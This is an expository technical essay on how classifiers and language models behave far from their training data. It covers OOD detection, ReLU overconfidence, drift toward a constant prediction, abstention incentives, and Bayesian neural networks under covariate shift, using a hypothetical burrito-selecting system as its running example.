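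Turner did not specify *g*, but the choice matters a great deal. With ten measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, a box with sides of 0.2 fills about a ten-millionth of the space. Doubling every side makes the box 1,024 times larger, yet it still fills only about a ten-thousandth. A penalty on the raw share would still be tiny compared with the errors, while a penalty on its logarithm would rise by 10 bits.

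Volume can also be hard to measure. For a decision tree, a program can add up the volumes of the boxes that the branches define. For a network that classifies photographs, random images are almost never photographs of anything, so they give little idea of how large the "cat" region is. Turner suggested measuring volume in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. In the earlier *Ambiguity Detection*, he worried that this assumes the compressed version also represents unfamiliar inputs well, but he later decided that the volumes would still be useful. His worry seems justified for burritos. If the compression loses information about the toxin, the latent numbers are no better than camera images for telling a poisoned burrito from a safe one.

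### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Engineers already build narrow boundaries. A one-class classifier learns from examples of a single class, usually normal cases, and rejects inputs that differ too much from them. Many OOD detectors work this way, for example by measuring how far an input lies from the bulk of the training data.

But a classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier on progressively brighter versions of its test pictures. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the pictures become out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector that rejects all the pictures at the 80% step throws away four correct answers for every wrong one. A perfect OOD detector would also miss every mistake on an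 ordinary picture. The paper therefore argues that engineers should judge a safety monitor by how many of the classifier's errors it catches.

The two goals also conflict in practice. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used one confidence score to detect both errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several later studies in which methods tuned to detect OOD inputs were generally worse at detecting errors. For a burrito maker, the more serious failure is a harmful burrito that the detector classifies as normal.

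Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are poorly suited even to finding OOD inputs. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distance from the training data could be used to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The network had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537. Guessing would give 0.5. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of their benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar things.

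Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a document detector with an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the training data, so it was correct to classify memos as familiar. After retraining without them, the AUROC was 0.911. However, the corrected tests partly support Li and colleagues. Across 19 of them, a simple classifier that had seen labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The information needed to recognise OOD examples was available, but the detectors had no labels to show which differences mattered.

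Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, keep OOD detection as one of three monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks that the aircraft is within the conditions its designers specified. The OOD monitor flags images that meet those conditions but differ from the training data, and the third looks for signs of abnormal behavior in the network. This seems a sensible use of OOD detection, since it doesn't require the unusual inputs to be the ones the network gets wrong.

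### What counts as small or close

A volume penalty needs a way to measure volume, though it doesn't need a list of hypotheses about poison. Suppose a rule allows up to a milligram of some toxin on a scale that runs to one gram. The rule excludes 99.9% of the scale, which reduces the logarithm of the volume by about 10 bits. If the program instead stores the logarithm of the amount, on a scale from a billionth of a gram to one gram, the same rule excludes only a third of the scale and reduces the logarithm of the volume by 0.6 bits. If the rule takes 5 bits to write down and γ is 1, the learner adopts it only in the first case.

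Densities also depend on the units, as they did for the MAP learner. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that re-encoding the data without losing information should not change the correct answer. Li and colleagues note that a ratio of two densities does not change, because the re-encoding affects both equally. Taylor's two rules use such ratios, so they avoid this problem.

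A ratio can also give a different answer from a density. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and strange ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that rejects low density under the familiar curve will reject −3 before it rejects 2. A detector that uses the ratio will reject 2 first, because −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the familiar curve as under the strange one, while 2 is about seven times as likely under the strange one. But using the ratio requires some knowledge of the strange inputs, and the designer of a burrito maker may not have it.

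Either approach still requires choosing which features to use. A commenter on Taylor's post observed that most arrangements of atoms closer to one training burrito than to any other would be toxic, so atomic positions are the wrong way to measure closeness. The training method can also change which inputs look strange. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network and found that some advanced training recipes made detection worse.

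Good features reduce the designer's work. A system that measures toxins and finds none in its examples can reject a poisoned burrito without any hypothesis that poison is bad. But measuring everything doesn't work. Suppose the system takes 1,000 independent measurements and adds up their squared distances from the average, in standard deviations. Ordinary burritos score about 1,000, give or take 45. A toxin level six standard deviations too high adds only about 36, so the poisoned burrito looks ordinary. With ten measurements, the same toxin level would stand out, but only if the designer had chosen to measure that toxin.

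## What a single trained network does far from its data

Most neural network classifiers have no narrow boundary of this kind. Engineers train them to label familiar inputs correctly, but the networks also produce an answer for every other input. Two results about those answers seem to contradict each other. In one, a network's confidence increases as inputs get further from the training data. In the other, its output drifts towards the answer it would give with no information about the input.

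### Certainty along a straight line

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved the first result for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function of the input. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

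Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The proof has four steps:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some α the line stays in a single region for good.
2. In that last region, class *k* has the score α⟨*v_k*, *x*⟩ + *a_k*, where *v_k* is a list of weights and *a_k* is a constant.
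3. One class has the largest ⟨*v_k*, *x*⟩, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The probability of that class therefore approaches 1:

$$P(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-\alpha \langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}}$$

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this condition failing in a normally trained network. The phrase "almost any" excludes the directions in which two classes tie exactly.

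The logistic classifier of freshness has only one region, so it behaves like this from the start. A deep network's boundary can bend many times near the data, but it eventually stops bending. In some directions, a burrito classifier becomes certain that the object is not a burrito, which does no harm, but a search needs only one direction in which the classifier becomes certain that the object is a burrito.

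Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gap between the top score and the others still grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. Bayesian corrections can reduce the confidence, and so can a different network design. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

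Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they brought the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

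They also measured average confidence on unscaled images. The second column below is for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The third is for a network also trained to assign every class equal probability on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise as well |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
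| CIFAR-100 (other everyday things) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The ordinary network was less confident about strange pictures than about familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above 10%, the level that would correspond to complete ignorance among ten classes. The extra training removed its confidence in noise without reducing accuracy, but did not remove its confidence in pictures of classrooms or CIFAR-100 images. Even after that training, multiplying noise by a median factor of 45 raised its confidence to 99.9%, as the theorem predicts.

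### Drifting towards a constant

The fall in confidence on strange pictures is part of a wider pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compared networks' predictions with what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

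$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}(f, y_i)$$

For an ordinary classifier, the constant assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For a network trained to predict a number with squared error, it is the average training label. They found that predictions tend to move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data.

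Kang and colleagues used eight datasets: CIFAR-10, the larger picture collection ImageNet, household objects, two collections in which the test pictures show new varieties of familiar categories, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and noisy pictures, sketches, clip art and lesions from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The OOD score is this classifier's average probability of correctly attributing an unfamiliar input to the unfamiliar set. A score of 0.5 means that it can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means that it always can.

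The paper acknowledges that its score can be high even for inputs the network should handle well, such as a set of only the black cats from a training set of cats. The test on Amazon reviews may also exaggerate the effect, because it used only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong. But the trend appeared with three kinds of loss and with both convolutional networks and transformers, so it doesn't depend on the reviews.

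Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues argue that training leaves the weights responsive mainly to the few combinations of features that the training data use. A strange input often matches these combinations poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. They also calculated what a network would produce if the signal vanished completely in one of its last layers, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

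An alternative explanation is that all the outputs get smaller on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments with networks that predict both a number and its likely spread ruled this out, because the predicted spread grew on those inputs, as the constant solution requires.

### When each result applies

A simplified last layer can produce both behaviours. Let *u_k* be what the input contributes to the score of class *k*, *b_k* the contribution of the biases, and *s* the strength of the signal:

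$$\text{score}_k = s\,u_k + b_k$$

Suppose ten classes are equally common and have equal biases, and a typical training input adds 8 to the score of one class and nothing to the others. With *s* = 1, the network is 99.7% confident. If blurring the picture reduces *s* to a quarter, the confidence falls to 45%. At *s* = 0 it is 10%, the constant solution. If the input's signal is doubled instead, so that *s* = 2, the confidence rises to 99.9999%.

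The two results therefore describe different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues follow a line on which the signal eventually grows without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly study blurring, noise and changes of style, which weaken the features the network uses. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1. It covers networks with no biases before the last layer. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the signal, so Hein's result would apply again if inputs could grow.

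Marinho Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, reconcile the results mainly by the kind of output a network produces. They note that softmax probabilities can't diverge and that normalisation layers keep internal signals bounded, whereas a network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few measurements has neither limit. They trained small networks on the squares of numbers between −3 and 3. Above 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6*x* − 9, so at 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. The output of a network with GELU units, a smoother relative of the ReLU common in language models, also grew in a straight line on both sides of the range. At 200 it was about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

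This accounts for outputs that grow without limit, but only partly for extreme confidence. A softmax keeps probabilities from exceeding 1, but it doesn't keep them from approaching 1, which is what Hein's theorem predicts.

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size for each input separately. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that infinitely wide networks without it can produce outputs of any size for some training sets, while a single such layer keeps the average output bounded for every training set. In the paper's experiments with small networks, one such layer was enough to stop the output from growing.

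A bounded output is not necessarily cautious. If the scores (logits) of two classes can differ by at most 10, the network's confidence can still reach 99.995%. A bounded output also doesn't have to approach the optimal constant. When Marinho Rocha and colleagues used sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, the network's output settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the best constant for those squares is 3. Conversely, Kang and colleagues saw the drift in networks with no normalisation. How an input differs from the data therefore seems to matter more than whether the network has a normalisation layer.

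### Strange inputs that keep a strong signal

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions did not drift towards the constant as expected. In one, they altered handwritten digits in the direction that most increased a network's error, producing adversarial inputs. The second classifier could easily tell these from ordinary digits, yet the network's predictions lay further from the constant than they did for ordinary digits. The altered digits matched the network's weights better and produced a stronger signal. The other case was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

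The adversarial case matters most for a burrito maker, since a search for the highest score also selects inputs that match the weights unusually well. In Hein's measurements, a search near noise images raised average confidence from 82.5% to 100.0%, so the drift gives little protection against a search.

A poisoned burrito's score can escape the drift even without a search. Poisoning adds a toxin but leaves intact the features that the network relies on, which blurring would remove. If the training labels never required the network to detect the toxin, the signal from those features can stay at full strength, and the poisoned burrito then scores the same as a safe one.

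### When the constant is cautious

If the drift does occur, whether it produces caution depends on the constant. A network trained on five burritos and five other objects has a constant of 50%, so a rule that requires 99% confidence that an object is a burrito rejects inputs far from its training data. If the training set is instead 199 burritos and one other object, the constant is 99.5%, and the same rule accepts those inputs.

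Marinho Rocha and colleagues argue that drifting towards a constant is in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to question a plausible value in the middle of the range. If a network estimates that a blurred face is 900 years old, anyone can see the mistake, but an estimate of 35 looks reasonable even if it is only the average age in the training data. The argument is strongest for networks that output a single number, because if a network also predicts the spread, the growing spread gives some warning.

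A designer can instead choose the loss so that the best constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier the option of abstaining, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the most likely class is correct with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better than abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above 0.8. If there are ten equally common classes and the network has to choose without seeing the input, guessing any class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain.

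In one study, researchers trained networks to predict the reward for each option, including abstaining, and then chose the option with the highest prediction. On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the pictures became stranger. They also earned considerably more reward on strange pictures than ordinary classifiers, which always answered.

The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the ordinary classifiers couldn't abstain. A program could let them abstain by withholding every answer below 80% confidence, the point below which answering has a negative expected reward. Kang and colleagues included a classifier with a confidence threshold as an upper limit on performance, but they calibrated it on the strange pictures, which a designer wouldn't normally have. Both methods work only if the network's confidence falls far enough. Hein's CIFAR-10 network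 averaged 80.0% confidence on house numbers, which is the break-even point, so it would probably have answered on many of them.

Rewards don't remove the effect of label frequencies either. Suppose accepting a good burrito earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 100, and rejecting earns 0. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, always accepting averages −49.5, so the best constant choice is to reject. With 199 good examples and one bad one, always accepting averages about +0.5, so the best constant choice is to accept.

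### Language models and unfamiliar questions

A similar default appears in language models, but it depends on fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to answer the fine-tuning questions that were unfamiliar to it. It can't work out the answers to those fine-tuning questions from what it has learned, so it learns the blind guess that works best across all of them.

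They tested this on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C a 50% probability each. In a trivia experiment, they labelled the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random, familiarity made no difference to how often the model gave that reply.

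Rewards worked in the same way. Models earned +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing was better, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. They increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0.

Common tests of language models reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit at most. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With a target of 80%, the deduction is 4 points, as in the classification example.

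How much a model knows and how readily it abstains can vary separately. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama abstained on about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma abstained on less than 3% and was wrong on 59%. Two newer models, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each abstained on about half the questions, which the paper considers too many to be useful.

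Models also answer questions that lack necessary information. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed the key detail from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. Removing the detail raised their error rate on the questions they answered from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that expressed doubt rose only from 22% to 27%. The models were instructed to give accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification.

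The models may contain the information needed to abstain but not use it well. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's scores, just before it replied, for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in the earlier layers shifted the difference towards answering, and later components did too little to reverse this. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often.

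Better rewards may not be enough to close this gap. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B with rewards of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining, which makes τ the break-even confidence. At τ = 0.8 these are the rewards from the classification example divided by five. The reward training used only 504 questions per run and brought no consistent improvement. A separate model trained to predict whether an answer was correct did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it accepted more trivia answers (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of those were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On a second set of questions it also beat the filter, but scored worse than a system that always abstains. The rewards made abstaining worthwhile in the right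 cases, but the separate model couldn't reliably identify those cases on unfamiliar data.

### Is a trained network a random draw from the posterior?

Training a network with a penalty on complexity resembles a search for the MAP hypothesis. Another account treats training as a random draw from the posterior, so the probability that a network learns a given hypothesis is roughly that hypothesis's posterior weight.

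The mathematical case for this concerns stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. At each step the program estimates from a small batch of examples how to change the weights, and the choice of batch adds noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the assumptions: the steps are small, each batch is a small part of the data, and the noise changes only slowly as the weights change. The weights θ then wander and eventually settle into a tempered posterior:

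$$P_T(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta \mid D)^{1/T}$$

The temperature *T* rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. At *T* = 1 the distribution is the ordinary posterior, and it concentrates on the MAP choice as *T* approaches zero.

Real training may stop long before the weights settle, or never reach some regions of weight space. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that, with reasonable settings, the weights locally approach a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions training can reach, and it reports supporting experiments. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. One known method would do so in principle but would take unrealistically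 long, and ordinary gradient descent also departs from the posterior on small scales. The paper favors the weaker claim that the architecture gives simple functions a large share of the possible weight settings, and that training samples fairly evenly from the settings that fit the data.

Even the strong claim wouldn't make a single network cautious. If training draws one of the two burrito rules at random, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 80% of runs produce a network that accepts the poisoned burrito with certainty, and the rest produce one that rejects it. The mixture's probability of 0.8 appears only in the average over many such networks. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are squared and then normalised, so the share of runs that produce the broad rule rises to 94%. Under the weaker claim, training would also favour the broad rule if that rule is simpler and therefore corresponds to more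 settings of the network's parameters.

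## Bayesian neural networks under changed inputs

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many possible settings of its weights, where ordinary training keeps only one. Each setting *w* is a hypothesis, and the average is the Bayesian mixture:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w \mid D)\,dw$$

The prior is usually a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on zero for each weight.

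### Sampling the posterior and approximating it

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size. The closest substitute is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior as if it were a landscape and records the particle's positions. If the simulation runs long enough, these positions are samples from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 specialised processors for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

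Methods that need less computation are generally less accurate. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the MAP weights that is wide in directions where the posterior falls slowly. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during training and prediction, and averages several predictions. Variational inference looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simple family of distributions, usually one that treats the weights as independent.

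These methods can differ considerably from the average they approximate. In the HMC study, one HMC run chose the same label as the other two runs combined on 94% of ordinary test pictures, while variational inference matched HMC on 89% and a single ordinary network matched it on 85%. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, the figures fell to 86%, 75% and 72%. A result for one kind of Bayesian neural network therefore may not hold for another, and the main evidence for caution comes from the kind that needs less computation.

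### A limit on confidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU network becomes certain of some class when almost any input grows large enough. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent this when there are two classes. Let φ be the features that the last layer receives, μ the mean of its weights and Σ their covariance. The network's confidence is then approximately σ(|*z*|), where σ is the logistic function and

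$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

When the input grows, the features eventually grow in proportion to it, and so does the numerator. But the uncertainty in the denominator also grows in proportion, so the ratio levels off. The confidence in the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

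where λ_min is the variance in the direction in which the weights are most certain. The theorem assumes that this variance is above zero, and that the formula for *z*, known as the probit approximation, is accurate enough to replace the exact average. The Gaussian doesn't have to be a good approximation of the posterior. A second theorem gives a similar limit for a Gaussian over all the layers, but it also treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their mean.

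The logistic classifier of freshness had a slope of 2 and a boundary at 5. Suppose the slope is now uncertain, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability for an ordinary burrito at 7 falls from 98% to 92%, and the probability for an impossible one at 100 falls from practically 100% to 96%, which is also the limit. The impossible burrito still scores highest, so a search for the best burrito would still choose it. Requiring a probability of 99% would reject the impossible burrito, but also every ordinary one.

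Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer method on images of random noise that they had multiplied by 2,000. The theorem covers only two classes, but the method usually worked with more:

| Training pictures | Ordinary network's confidence | With last-layer Laplace | Complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 1% |
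| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10% |

The digits show how weak a limit below 100% can be. A Laplace approximation over all the layers brought their figure down to 55.6%.

The gain on real pictures was smaller. On pictures of house numbers, the last-layer method lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar pictures from 97.1% to 92.8%. The AUROC for telling the two apart rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Some of the caution also came from how Kristiadi and colleagues set the prior. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, and they chose the width to give high confidence on familiar pictures and low confidence on noise.

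### Uncertainty that grows faster than the score

The limit stays above complete ignorance because the average score and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to the network's finite number of ReLUs. Beyond the last bend in its output, nothing new can happen. Their remedy adds infinitely many ReLUs that bend further and further out, each with a random weight that averages zero. Along a single measurement, at distance *d* from the centre of the data, this adds a variance of

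$$\frac{s\,d^3}{3}$$

to the score, where *s* is a strength that the designer sets. The standard deviation now grows like *d*^1.5 while the average score grows like *d*, so *z* shrinks towards zero. The theorem concludes that confidence approaches 1/*C* for any number of classes *C*, which is complete ignorance. It assumes a ReLU network with a Gaussian over its weights, and it relies on the linear treatment of the network and a version of the probit approximation for many classes. The data should also lie close to the centre, so that the extra variance hardly affects familiar inputs.

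In the freshness example, the centre is 5. With *s* = 1, the impossible burrito's probability falls from 96% to 64%, and the ordinary one at 7 gets 89%. The highest score is at about 7.5, so a search would return an ordinary burrito. But with *s* = 0.01, which barely changes the probabilities in the familiar range, the highest score is at 16.5, twice as fresh as anything in the data. The theorem guarantees ignorance at an infinite distance for any positive *s*, but the result of a search depends on the scores at much shorter distances.

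Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the extension to the network's hidden layers, to detect unfamiliar inputs that are not extremely far from the training data. For CIFAR-10, the average false-positive rate across five unfamiliar datasets fell from 29.8% to 24.2%, at a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate. That improvement depended on tuning *s* with noise images; when they tuned it on familiar images alone, the rate was 29.6%.

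Distance from the training data is a poor way to detect poison, since a poisoned burrito can be of ordinary size, weight and freshness. Last-layer methods also can't help if training has taught the earlier layers to ignore a toxin, because the last layer then receives no information about it, however uncertain its weights are.

### Worse accuracy on corrupted pictures

The HMC study tested a close approximation of the full average, in which every layer can vary. The approximation classified 89.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 83.4% for a single trained network. On corrupted pictures the advantage disappeared, with the approximation averaging 70.9% and the single network 71.0%.

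Some corruptions were much worse than that. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, looked for the cause. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. The "pixelate" corruption reduces a picture to coarse blocks, but people can still easily recognise it. At the strongest level of this corruption, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the MAP network 69%, although the average led by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary test pictures.

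They found the same pattern in small networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Test images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise added | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the HMC runs may not have explored the whole posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had found no sign of this in the predictions on ordinary pictures. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that the runs' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. The runs agreed on 90% of ordinary pictures, but on less than 60% of the pictures in some corrupted sets.

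Averaging also helped in one test that resembles the burrito problem. Izmailov and colleagues changed the training digits so that ten pixels revealed the label. A rule about those pixels and a rule about the digit's shape then both fitted the data. When the pixels no longer revealed the label, a convolutional network with HMC got 64.3% right, compared with 48.6% for MAP, probably because the average included some settings that relied on shape.

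### Dead pixels

Handwritten digits sit in the middle of the image, so the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and zero times any weight is zero. The weights on these "dead" pixels therefore have no effect on how well the network fits the data, and Bayes' rule leaves their distribution exactly as it was:

$$P(w_{\text{dead}} \mid D) = P(w_{\text{dead}})$$

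The MAP network sets each of these weights to its most likely value, which is zero under the usual prior. The Bayesian average uses the full prior distribution.

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the digit experiments, and a corruption raises 100 dead pixels from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect the MAP network, but in each sampled network it shifts the input to every first-layer hidden unit by the sum of 100 random weights, which has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the sampled networks doesn't cancel these shifts, because a ReLU lets positive shifts through and blocks negative ones. A unit that would otherwise receive zero now has an average output of 0.4. The later layers weren't trained on such shifts, so accuracy falls.

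The same happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior spread and affects the output once noise makes the pixels unequal. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to digits in selected directions. Noise in the 50 directions where the training data varied least hurt the HMC network but hardly affected MAP, while noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. Shifting an image sideways preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels, which explains why it did little harm to convolutional networks.

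Small training sets leave more of these relations in place. With 50 training digits, MAP classified 66.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and HMC 53.4%. With 100, they classified 74.3% and 65.4% correctly, and with 1,000 they did equally well. A training set of ten burritos and non-burritos would leave most combinations of measurements undetermined.

The mechanism also explains why some approximations that need less computation do better on changed inputs. Variational inference with independent weights can't represent two weights whose sum is fixed and whose difference is free, so it narrows the distributions of both. This narrowing doesn't protect against a pixel that is always black. Monte Carlo dropout builds on an approximate MAP solution, which has already pushed the unused weights towards zero.

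### A toxin that was always absent

Ignoring a pixel that was always zero in training helps if a later change in it is noise, but hurts if the change matters. Suppose a burrito classifier has a toxin sensor that read zero for all ten training objects, and the prior on the sensor's weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ordinary burrito gets a score of 4, which is a probability of 98%. A poisoned burrito is identical except that the sensor reads 10. The MAP classifier sets the sensor's weight to zero, so it still accepts the poisoned burrito at 98%. The Bayesian average gives it 65% by the probit formula, so a rule that requires 90% would reject it, and a search for the highest probability would choose the burrito without the toxin.

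The averaged prediction is cautious here because the model has no information about what the toxin does. Half of the sampled weights are positive, so in half of the hypotheses the toxin raises the probability that the burrito is good. A harmless herb with its own sensor would get the same 65%.

This classifier is linear, so the uncertainty lowers its confidence without changing which label it predicts. In a deep network, the random weights can also change the label, as they did for the digits. Low accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether a Bayesian network is conservative. A network that labels a noisy 3 as an 8 with 30% confidence is wrong, but a system with a strict confidence threshold would withhold the answer.

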